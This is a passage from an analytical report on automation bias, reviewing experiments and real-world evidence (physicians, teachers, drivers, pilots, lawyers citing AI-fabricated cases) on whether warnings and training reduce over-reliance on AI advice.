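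| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment made people with AI more accurate, and where advice was optional, they asked for it less often. When they were reminded at each question, payment also led them to decline to answer a little more often. But the gap in refusals between people with and without AI barely changed. In the experiment with optional advice and reminders, the gap was 30 percentage points without payment and 33 with it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on refusals, but they found no sign of this.

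Under that experiment's payment rule, people with AI would have lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, and people without it about 3 cents. Anyone could have avoided a loss by declining every time.

The researchers chose these questions because the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. More advanced models often answered most of them correctly, though all those tested failed on the hardest one. The results therefore describe what people do when an AI system is wrong, but don't measure how often AI systems are wrong in ordinary use. It is unknown whether refusals would fall as sharply with a system that is usually right.

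Marcoccia and colleagues argue that deferring to the AI can't have been sensible delegation because its advice was usually wrong, but the participants hadn't been told that. Someone who had had good experiences with chatbots could reasonably have expected this one to know the colour of a football shirt. The fall in correct answers, from 27.5 to 9.2 percent across the unpaid conditions of the last three experiments, is more troubling, because some people must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

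The experiments didn't include a warning that the model is usually wrong about visual details in films, though one would have been useful. IBM Think, an IBM publication that discussed the findings with Capraro, noted that the study tested no safeguards such as uncertainty labels or source links. Whether a warning would help probably depends on why people stopped declining to answer. If they trusted the AI, lowering their trust could help. But Marcoccia and colleagues also suggest that having an answer available may make the downside of committing to one seem smaller, and a reader could believe the warning and still find it easier to type the answer in front of her.

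### How the answer competes with the notice

An AI answer usually reads as though it were right, even when it carries a notice that it may be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues point out that false answers can be as fluent, confident and coherent as correct ones. Readers who judge an answer by how well it is written will therefore find nothing in it to support the notice.

In a large experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), explanations led people to rate answers more highly, ask fewer follow-up questions and rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Source citations and noticeable inconsistencies in the explanations reduced reliance on incorrect answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation makes an answer feel complete and that a link makes it easier to check. A "check important info" notice would probably work better beside a link to the information.

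Another approach is to put the doubt in the wording of the answer itself. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared how confident language models were in their answers with how confident people thought they were, and found a systematic gap. When the researchers adjusted the wording to match the model's actual confidence, the gap narrowed and people became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The disclaimer in Bo, Wan and Anderson's experiment generally failed to improve sensitivity in this way. Unlike a standing notice, matched wording varies from one answer to the next, but it can't help when a model is confident and wrong.

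In a difficult quiz with a chatbot that mixed false answers with correct ones, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2025) found that the chatbot's politeness made people less susceptible to the false ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview of the risks of human-like AI, reports that people who attribute knowledge or intelligence to an AI system may also rely on it more, but this link does not prove causation. The overview also notes that Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like cues cause cognitive surrender. Fluency and a confident tone are plausible causes of over-reliance, but neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia and colleagues isolated their effect.

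Organisations that post a disclaimer often also promote their chatbot as reliable, and Blanchard and colleagues warn that this promotion can suppress the scepticism the disclaimer is supposed to create. An experiment that shows people only the disclaimer may therefore overestimate its effect in a workplace where management has promoted the tool.

### Seeing the same warning again

People may stop noticing a warning they see every day, which psychologists call habituation. Todkar infers something like it from ratings of the AI paragraphs, where a banner at the top scored 3.11 for influence and no disclaimer scored 3.12. But the survey did not track what people looked at or vary how often they had seen a notice before. The ratings are very weak evidence of habituation because they are nearly identical, the sample was small, and people answered the question even when there was no disclaimer.

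The other experiments were too short to measure habituation properly. Bo, Wan and Anderson kept their disclaimer on the screen throughout, but only for one study session, and the medical students saw the notice with three cases. To measure habituation, researchers would have to follow people through hundreds of answers and record whether they still looked at the notice and whether they checked the answers less over time.

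However, medical students who use ChatGPT had probably seen its standard notice many times before taking part. If so, Kıyak and colleagues compared people who had just been reminded with people who had not, and their trial can't show how the notice affects someone who has never considered that ChatGPT can be wrong. This earlier exposure may have affected the results, because most of any benefit from a notice may come from the first few times people see it.

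If the effect fades, habituation is one possible cause. Another is that readers notice the warning every time but give more weight to the long run of good answers they have received, as in the counting model described earlier. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by changing the warning's colour and wording after several weeks. The change should restore the effect if readers had stopped noticing the warning, but not if they had noticed it and decided that the system was reliable anyway. A new design would also be an easy remedy for habituation, though readers would presumably get used to it too.

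### Noticing the AI's influence

People who see a warning may still not know how much an AI answer has already influenced them. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) compared what students reported about this influence with what they did. At a Chinese university, 342 undergraduates worked through 24 reasoning and information-evaluation tasks. One group worked alone, a second could consult ChatGPT after giving an initial answer, and a third consulted ChatGPT and then answered three questions before finalising their choice: what their own reason for the answer was, which parts of the AI's explanation had evidence behind them, and what would make them reject its recommendation.

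After every task, students in the two ChatGPT groups rated how much ChatGPT had influenced them. The correlation between these ratings and whether their final answer matched ChatGPT's recommendation was only 0.24 without the reflection questions, but 0.51 with them. Students who answered the questions accepted 39.7 percent of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations, compared with 62.4 percent in the other ChatGPT group, and spent about 18 seconds longer on each task. The questions made students reconsider a particular answer before committing to it, so they were closer to forced deliberation than to a warning.

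The reported figures for these results are inconsistent. Without the reflection questions, ChatGPT was right on 66.3 percent of tasks, and students' final answers matched its recommendation about 59 percent of the time. If they also accepted 62.4 percent of its wrong recommendations, they can't have been right on more than about 51 percent of tasks, yet Ren reports 72.4 percent. The same figures imply that students accepted wrong recommendations more often than right ones, but Ren states that they usually followed correct advice. At least one figure must be wrong, so these results don't prove that the questions reduced over-reliance without making students reject good advice.

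Ren also concludes that students without the reflection questions tended to underestimate their reliance. The calculation can't establish this, because it measures each student's reported and actual reliance relative to the average across both ChatGPT groups. It could show that one group reported less reliance than the other for the same actual reliance, but not that either group reported too little.

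Even a perfect match between ratings and answers would leave some doubt about what students had noticed. A student who would have chosen the same answer anyway can agree with ChatGPT without relying on it, and would be right to report that it had little influence. Ren recorded an initial answer for every task, so a follow-up could ask students later to pick out the answers they had changed after consulting ChatGPT. This would test more directly whether they knew when the AI had changed their minds.

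## Trials with physicians and other professionals

Physicians and teachers have years of training they can use to judge a machine's advice, whereas laboratory volunteers usually know little about the task beyond what the experimenter has just taught them. Some of these professionals have also taken the kind of course an employer might use to meet the AI Act's literacy duty. Researchers have given them AI advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong, mostly in written cases and simulations where no patient or pupil could be harmed.

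### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

Between June and August 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan for the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts for them, and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their normal reference sources and could also open a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o for each case. Half of the physicians had access to unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six.

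Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses each participant considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Participants averaged 84.9 percent with error-free advice and 73.3 percent with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint. Participants' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice.

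These averages understate the harm in the three cases with planted errors, because both groups had the same sound advice on the other three. If the errors did not affect performance on those other cases, the adjusted gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The loss was probably larger still among participants who read a wrong recommendation, because only about 70 percent of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

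The course did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice. Because everyone in the trial had taken it, the results don't show whether it helped them a great deal or not at all. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, likewise notes that the trial neither estimates the effect of training nor shows that training is ineffective. If flawed advice would have lowered untrained physicians' scores by 25 points, the course prevented 11 points of that loss. If they would have lost 14 points, as the trained physicians did, the course had no effect. If they would have lost only 8, the course made matters worse, perhaps by giving physicians confidence in a tool they had just learned to use. The results fit all three possibilities, so researchers would have to give the same sound and flawed recommendations to physicians who had not taken the course to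 find out which is correct.

The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, which makes the 14-point gap harder to interpret. On the three flawed cases, the comparison group had good advice, so the gap combines the harm of wrong advice with the lost benefit of good advice. A physician could reject the flawed recommendation and reason through the case alone, which would not be over-reliance, and still score below a colleague who had been given the answer.

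How much this matters depends on how much good advice helps. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians scored 76 percent with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it (an adjusted difference of 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8). If sound advice adds this little, most of the gap in scores in the Pakistani trial came from following errors. But Goh and colleagues did not test training, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) cites newer evidence that physicians may gain more from a model after structured instruction. A good course could even widen the gap between scores with sound and flawed advice by teaching people to use sound advice better.

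Cusacovich and colleagues estimated how often an AI assistant's wrong advice causes physicians to make the same error. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The assistant listened to all of them but displayed its suggestions in only some. When its leading suggestion was wrong and visible, the physician's first diagnosis matched it 55.8 percent of the time. When the suggestion was wrong and hidden, the diagnosis still matched 38.8 percent of the time, because physicians often made the same mistake by themselves. Counting every match as automation bias would therefore have greatly overstated the problem.

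The remaining 17 points could be due to chance (the odds of a match were 2.08 times as high with visible suggestions, interval 0.89 to 5.19). The assistant also helped physicians include the right diagnosis among the up to three they could submit, which they did in 74.6 percent of consultations with help and 62.3 percent without. The cases were deliberately difficult, the physicians working alone could not look anything up, and one of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

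### A traffic light for each recommendation

Physicians who know that ChatGPT makes errors still have to find them. Qazi's team tried to help them do so in a second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a preprint posted in June. The team gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and this time all of them received recommendations containing errors in three cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light.

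The registry entry by Lahore University of Management Sciences sets out how the team planned to produce the light:

1. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation.
2. Software averages the three ratings.
3. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100 percent, and green only at 100 percent.

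Suppose ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy is 85 percent. Ratings of 95, 90 and 40 average 75, and the light turns red. Ratings of 95, 90 and 85 average 90, and the light turns orange. Ratings of 99, 100 and 100 also turn it orange, so physicians would rarely see green unless the models often gave ratings of 100. The interface displayed its standard safety warning even when the light was green.

The team based the light on the average of three models' ratings because any one model may be more or less confident than its accuracy justifies. However, one of the three was GPT-5.1, which was rating its own advice.

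Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). An effect near the bottom of that range would have little practical value, while one near the top would be about as large as the 14.0-point harm from flawed advice in the 2025 trial. The two results cannot show how much of that harm the cues undo, because the trials made different comparisons. The 2025 trial compared flawed advice with sound advice, while the 2026 trial compared two groups given equally flawed advice, using another model and other physicians.

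The benchmark figure is the same for every case, like Skitka's constant "Verify" prompt, which made no significant difference to her students' errors. The light varies between recommendations, so it shows physicians which ones to check. This suggests that the light produced most of the effect in the Pakistani trial, but both cues appeared together, and confirming it would require another group shown only the benchmark figure.

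The result also suggests that the cues did more than make physicians distrust the advice in general. The score appears to cover all six cases, so physicians who rejected all the advice would have lost points on the three cases where it was sound. But a single score can't show how physicians did with sound and flawed advice separately, and the team has not yet released the data.

Lights like these may work less well outside a trial. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's advice by hand, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it might never have made, and which may have been easy for the other two models to detect. In a hospital the mistakes would be ChatGPT's own and would tend to come in hard cases, where all three models could be wrong in the same way and the light could show green. All the physicians had also had AI training (at least 10 hours, under the registered plan), and without it they might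 have ignored or misread the light.

### What experience protects against

Experienced professionals can also notice a wrong recommendation by comparing it with their own judgment. Dratsch and colleagues tested how far experience protects radiologists from being misled in a 2023 experiment, which Sánchez reviews in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed a new AI system was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

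| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The least and most experienced readers differed in accuracy by less than 3 points when the system's suggestions were right, but by almost 26 points when they were wrong. A hospital that checked only routine accuracy could hardly have told which readers would catch the system's mistakes. Even the most experienced readers got more than half of the images with wrong suggestions wrong. This is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that experts are susceptible to automation bias, but it also shows that they are less susceptible than beginners.

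These percentages do not transfer to a working clinic. Sánchez points out that the system was simulated, that its error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than in systems used clinically, and that the readings had no consequences. Like the laboratory volunteers, the readers may have been less careful because little was at stake, or more careful because errors were frequent. As in the 2025 physician trial, the study compared wrong suggestions with correct ones, not with unaided reading, so part of each drop comes from losing correct help.

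Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study that did include unaided reading. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median detection rate fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the AI. The readers had no useful AI advice on these cancers in either condition, so losing such advice cannot explain the drop. The study is small, and the researchers chose a set of images with unusually many errors, but it shows omission errors in professional readers.

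Experience was even more strongly associated with resistance to automation bias in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents at two levels of training. The residents judged written descriptions of breast images accompanied by AI risk estimates. Those at the higher level had about a tenth the odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). An effect that large from 20 people is likely to shrink in a larger replication.

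These radiology studies show that knowledge of radiology helps people resist wrong advice, but none of them tested a warning or a course on automation bias. An inexperienced radiologist who has read about over-reliance still can't see everything in an image that a senior colleague can.

### Teachers and a grade of 5 out of 10

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether professionals correct an error when the right answer is in plain view, as they should if lack of subject knowledge is the whole problem. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a pupil's exercise with five answers, a list marking each answer right or wrong, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was always wrong. In the harsh version, four answers were right and the pupil deserved 8. In the lenient version, only one was right and the pupil deserved 2. The experimenters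 randomly told teachers that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system, then asked what grade the work deserved.

The outcome was the distance between the teacher's grade and the fair one, so a teacher who kept the 5 was 3 points off. In the harsh version, teachers were on average 1.39 points from the fair grade when they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.59 points when they thought an AI had. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased this distance by 22 percent, based on a regression that adjusts for differences between the teachers and gives a gap of 0.30 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14 percent.

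In the lenient version, the label made no significant difference. The averages were 1.93 points with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label. The interval for the adjusted difference runs from −0.63 to 0.41, which does not rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. A combined analysis found that the label's effect differed significantly between the two versions. The AI label made teachers less likely to raise an unfairly low grade but had no clear effect on their willingness to remove undeserved points.

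These teachers rated the source of the grade on its ability, fairness, intentions, sense of responsibility and clarity of reasoning, and they rated "AI" markedly lower than "a colleague". Asked about AI grading in general, they were on average slightly unwilling to allow it and doubted that it was ethically acceptable. They reported less trust in the AI, yet they left its harsh grade standing more often than a colleague's. Monash University's press release, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, describes this result as greater trust. A course designed to lower the teachers' opinion of AI would have addressed an attitude that was already sceptical.

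Goulas and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their result. They attribute most of the effect on harsh grades to the AI label making the grader seem more competent. This is hard to reconcile with their report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions. Teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so some may have adjusted their opinion to justify the grade they had just chosen.

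The subgroup results bear only loosely on AI literacy, because being comfortable with technology is not the same as knowing how AI fails. The label had a significant effect on harsh grades among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees, or described themselves as good with technology. It had no significant effect among those who rated their technological skills lower. Goulas and colleagues advise caution because the intervals for some of these groups overlap. Still, the pattern does not suggest that familiarity with technology alone makes people better overseers.

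Most of the teachers' deference was not specific to AI. Even when the grade came from a colleague, they corrected only about half of a three-point error that the list in front of them made obvious. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice impaired physicians' diagnoses about as much whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert. Part of what people call automation bias may therefore be a general reluctance to overrule an answer already given, which a warning about machines would not address.

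The teachers had no pupil in front of them and spent only a few minutes on the task, in return for which the researchers donated 50 cents to charity. Real grading is also harder because teachers don't get a list of which answers are right. Time pressure and ambiguity could make teachers defer more to the AI or rely more on their own judgement.

### Professionals who rely too little

Other graders did the opposite and checked everything. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people with expertise in the subject oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most of them initially graded every test themselves and then compared their grades with the AI's, which is thorough but leaves no reason to use the AI. Some participants were more selective and looked first at tests with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse, or at tests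 that a student had only just failed. Workshop participants know that researchers are watching them and have a limited number of tests to grade, so they may check far more than they would at the end of a term.

People can also give AI advice too little weight. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants under-responded to an AI system's predictions, largely because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A general warning might have restored some of that effort, but it would also have given people who already overestimated their own accuracy another reason to discount good predictions. The experiment did not focus on professionals, who may be better or worse judges of their own accuracy.

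The trial by Goh and colleagues may show the same problem in physicians. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent on the cases, while physicians who could consult it scored 76 percent, so they left much good advice unused. Goh and colleagues suggested that some physicians had dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression. They did not test this explanation, and the physicians could also have scored lower because they prompted the model poorly and got worse answers.

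Evidence from real consultations is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians saw their patients with the help of a pre-consultation chatbot. The researchers tried to tell from the physicians' notes which consultations had involved the chatbot, and did little better than guessing. They also found no significant differences in how physicians recorded histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment. They take this as compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt what the chatbot had written. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison does not isolate the cases in which the chatbot was wrong. A physician who accepted one wrong suggestion in fifty would be making a serious mistake without giving her notes as a whole a recognisable style.

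These results rule out the simple claim that professionals defer to AI. The same person may accept a harsh grade, regrade a whole stack of tests and ignore a correct diagnosis, depending on the direction of the error, how easily she can check it and how confident she is. The results are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that training leaves much over-reliance in place, because none of the contrary studies tested training or a warning. They do make it harder to defend warning only against over-reliance, since that is poor advice for a physician who is already rejecting the system's best suggestions.

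It is still unknown whether such a message leads professionals to overcorrect, as lawyers fear a strict duty might. To test this directly, researchers would teach some physicians about automation bias and not others, give all of them a mix of right and wrong recommendations, and count both the right ones they reject and the wrong ones they accept. The closest evidence comes from the comparison group in the 2025 trial. After 20 hours of training that included critical evaluation of AI output, those physicians still reached the right leading diagnosis in 90.5 percent of cases when ChatGPT's advice was sound, which makes a general habit of rejecting it unlikely.

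## Evidence from drivers, pilots and lawyers

The physicians and teachers in those trials knew that no patient or pupil would be harmed. Drivers, pilots and lawyers use automated systems where a mistake can kill someone or end a career, and many of them have been warned. Crash reports and court orders record what some of them did afterwards. These records rarely show what they would have done without a warning, because regulators and professional bodies usually warn everyone at once.

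### The Volvo test track

Volvo Cars gave its test drivers more thorough warnings than most car buyers get. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving, supervised a car that steered and kept its distance by itself on a test track in Sweden. The car followed a robot-controlled vehicle at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, that vehicle swerved and revealed a stationary object about three seconds ahead, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag. For 76 of the drivers, the test car did not react to the object, so they had to brake or steer themselves.

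Sixteen of these 76 drivers had read detailed written instructions, and the other 60 had attended classroom training about a week earlier. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) re-analysed the same drives in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* and report that the instructors told drivers to supervise the car continuously and intervene whenever necessary, for example when there were potholes or objects in the lane. The drivers also knew they could override the car at any time.

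During the drive, anyone who looked away from the road for too long or too often received a message such as "Driver inattention – Keep eyes on road". Drivers who ignored it could get a stronger reminder, for example with a sound or a red icon. Thirty of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel and got a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds.

The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) still hit the object while looking at it. Crash rates were similar whether or not drivers had to hold the wheel, and some of those who crashed never touched it.

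Afterwards, 95 percent of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although the instructors had told them otherwise. They all also reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation. Among all 76 drivers, those with high trust generally reacted later than those with low trust, or not at all. But the drivers gave these ratings after the event, so the crash may have influenced their answers.

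Inattention only partly explains the crashes. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a further analysis in which 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had looked at the road relatively little in the preceding half-hour. But at the critical moment they were looking at the obstacle and still waiting for the car to deal with it. A reminder to watch the road could not correct that expectation.

The Straits Times column *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* uses the experiment to illustrate people's inclination to trust machines despite warnings. The experiment shows that some drivers still over-rely on the automation after detailed instructions. But it can't show that the instructions had no effect, because every driver who could have crashed had received them. The other 30 drivers received only brief, general instructions, but their car braked by itself, so they can't serve as a comparison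 group.

The setting may also have encouraged people to wait. They were on a closed track in their employer's car, with a safety driver in the back seat, and could reasonably have assumed that the engineers would not let them hit anything. Drivers on public roads have less reason to assume this, although they probably have much less training.

Experiencing a failure may change drivers' expectations only temporarily. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) used a driving simulator in which the automation failed during the third drive. Participants' trust fell immediately and later recovered completely. They monitored the system more when the failure began, but only until it ended. This supports the prediction that the effects of failures fade. However, the simulated system allowed drivers to do other things until they had to take over, so they had less reason to keep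 watching than the Volvo drivers did.

### The Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot helps with steering and speed, but the driver has to supervise it. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls were not sufficient to prevent misuse. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, had been investigating Autopilot since August 2021. CBT News reports that NHTSA found numerous collisions, some fatal, that it attributed to foreseeable misuse by drivers.

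Tesla delivered the recall remedy as a software update with stronger alerts. Teslarati reports that the car would also run extra checks when drivers used Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to Autosteer.

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy in Tesla's Autopilot recall was adequate. NHTSA's *Investigation* (2024) covers an estimated 2,031,220 cars and includes the question of whether the controls were prominent enough to address misuse. The agency's own tests and crashes that happened after the recall had raised concerns, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Tesla Recall Over Autopilot Probed* (2024). Hawkins reports at least 20 such crashes in *Tesla vehicles kept crashing even after the Autopilot software updates, NHTSA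 says*. Drivers also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it.

In a letter to Tesla that May, investigators wrote that they could find no difference between the warnings to pay attention before and after the update. NHTSA also asked how Tesla had used evidence of human behaviour to test the remedy. Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies automated driving safety, said that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible (Fortune, 2024).

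The later crashes don't prove that stronger alerts fail, because if the investigators were right, drivers may hardly have received stronger alerts. The crash count also doesn't account for how far people drove with Autopilot before and after the update. Some crashes may have had other causes, too. The *Preface to the Special Issue* on driver monitoring systems lists over-reliance as one factor in crashes with such systems, along with wrong beliefs about what the systems can do and confusion about which mode the car is in.

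False alerts may also have weakened the warnings. In interviews reported in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Tesla users complained of alerts to put their hands on the wheel when their hands were already there. Even without habituation to repeated alerts, a driver who often gets false ones has good reason to take the next one less seriously.

By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 percent of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not show whether drivers pay more attention after the update. NHTSA does not appear to have closed its review of the remedy. In March 2026, it escalated a separate investigation into how Tesla's software detects poor visibility. NHTSA's *Investigation* (2026) also covers the alerts that drivers receive.

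### Pilots and monitoring

Airline pilots get far more training than drivers in how automation fails, but regulators have still had to warn about pilots' reliance on it. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote in a safety alert to airlines that pilots were making more handling errors and that continuous use of automated systems does not reinforce the skills they need to fly by hand. It encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually when conditions allowed. Later that year, an FAA working group reported that pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and may be reluctant to intervene.

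In July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The pilot flying had unintentionally switched off the automatic control of airspeed. The aircraft slowed to about 103 knots instead of the intended 137, and the crew noticed too late. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that they had not monitored their airspeed sufficiently, probably because of expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation.

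The investigators could not say how much each of these causes contributed. The crash is also not a clear example of a failed warning, because the FAA wrote its alert for American airlines and Asiana is South Korean. Asiana's policy emphasised full use of automation and did not encourage pilots to fly manually on normal flights, so a pilot who acted on the alert would have gone against the airline's preference.

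In a January 2016 audit, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had no sufficient process for assessing how well pilots monitored automation or flew manually. The FAA was also poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand so, three years after the alert, it could not have said whether pilots had changed their behaviour in response.

By then the FAA had decided to require practice as well. Under a rule it issued in November 2013, airlines had until March 2019 to add more manual flying and training in monitoring to their simulator programmes. Airline pilots typically return to the simulator every six to twelve months and have to pass checks to keep flying. The Straits Times column cites this combination of training on how automation can fail and encouragement to fly by hand occasionally as one of aviation's lessons for other fields.

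Combining the two has several advantages. Real failures are so rare that most pilots would learn little about them from ordinary flights, but in a simulator an instructor can make the automation fail at any time and then review what the crew missed. Like the practice with failures in the Berlin experiments, regular sessions give pilots experience of automation failing, and they renew it before months of uneventful flying outweigh the last failure. Examiners can also observe whether a pilot notices a falling airspeed, which they couldn't learn from an attendance record.

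This evidence does not prove that awareness training has made flying safer. Pilots now routinely learn about the limits of human attention, and crash rates have fallen to historic lows, but aircraft, warning systems and air traffic control have also improved. Accident reports, on the other hand, tend to understate any benefit of training, because investigators study the crews who missed a problem and hardly ever those who caught one.

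### Fabricated citations in court

Courts have an advantage over accident investigators because anyone with access to a law library can check whether a cited case exists. In June 2023, a federal court in New York fined two lawyers $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* after they relied on cases that ChatGPT had made up. The court based its finding of bad faith on "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements", so it was punishing more than misplaced trust. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls expecting the wide publicity to "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake, an assumption he later called naive.

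In Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, the American Bar Association told law firm managers to establish clear policies on generative AI and said that how much checking a lawyer needs to do depends on the tool and the task. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, was stricter, advising lawyers to treat AI output as a draft by a first-day clerk and to check every line and citation.

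Prospect's *The use of artificial intelligence in courts* (2025) reports that a judge in England made the lawyers in a housing case pay costs personally after they cited five fake cases. A month later, Dame Victoria Sharp, then one of the country's most senior judges, called on the professional bodies to consider urgent action. She said guidance alone was not enough and more had to be done to make lawyers follow it.

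The French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin keeps the most widely cited record of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on content an AI system made up, and some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The list had 116 entries in May 2025, 712 at the end of December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,184 on 10 October 2026 (Vaquill AI, a legal data company, 2026). It grew by about 2.7 entries a day over the first period and 5.2 a day over the second.

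Many of the people responsible would never have seen a bar association's guidance. Of the 1,492 American entries in October 2026, 885 involved people representing themselves, according to Vaquill AI's count. Entries involving American lawyers are more relevant for judging the guidance, and they have risen even faster than the total, from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

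### Why the count is not a failure rate

A warning could make each lawyer more careful while the number of fake citations still rose, because more lawyers are using AI. Suppose that in one year lawyers draft 10,000 filings with AI, 1 in 100 contains a fake case, and courts notice 20 percent of the fakes. That leads to 20 decisions. The next year, they draft 100,000 such filings, only 1 in 200 contains a fake case, and courts notice 40 percent. That leads to 200 decisions, ten times as many, although the risk in each filing has halved.

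Nobody has the real figures for this calculation. Charlotin states that his list does not track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court filings, and Vaquill AI warns against reading it as a rate. Both use and detection appear to have increased. According to the newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina, Anand Shah and Joshua Levy found in a working paper that Americans have brought more cases without a lawyer, and filed more documents in them, since generative AI appeared. Judges and opposing lawyers also now know to look for fake citations, partly because of the publicity that was meant to prevent them.

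Still, the figures for lawyers make it hard to believe that warnings led to a large and general improvement. Entries rose almost fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025. If the risk in each filing stayed the same, growth in AI use and detection would have to explain the whole increase, for instance if use tripled and courts became five times as likely to notice a fake. If warnings had greatly reduced the risk, use and detection would have had to grow even more. That is possible, since few people were checking in 2024.

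### Lawyers who knew the risk

Individual cases are better evidence of what people do after a warning, because court orders often describe what the lawyer knew. In one case from May 2026, a law clerk found fabricated quotes in the first draft of a brief. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them, then filed the result without reading it, and the judge found seven false or misrepresented quotes. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the lawyer believed the output was accurate. Yet he had just learned that the same system had invented quotes in the same document, a far more specific warning than a general notice. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI.

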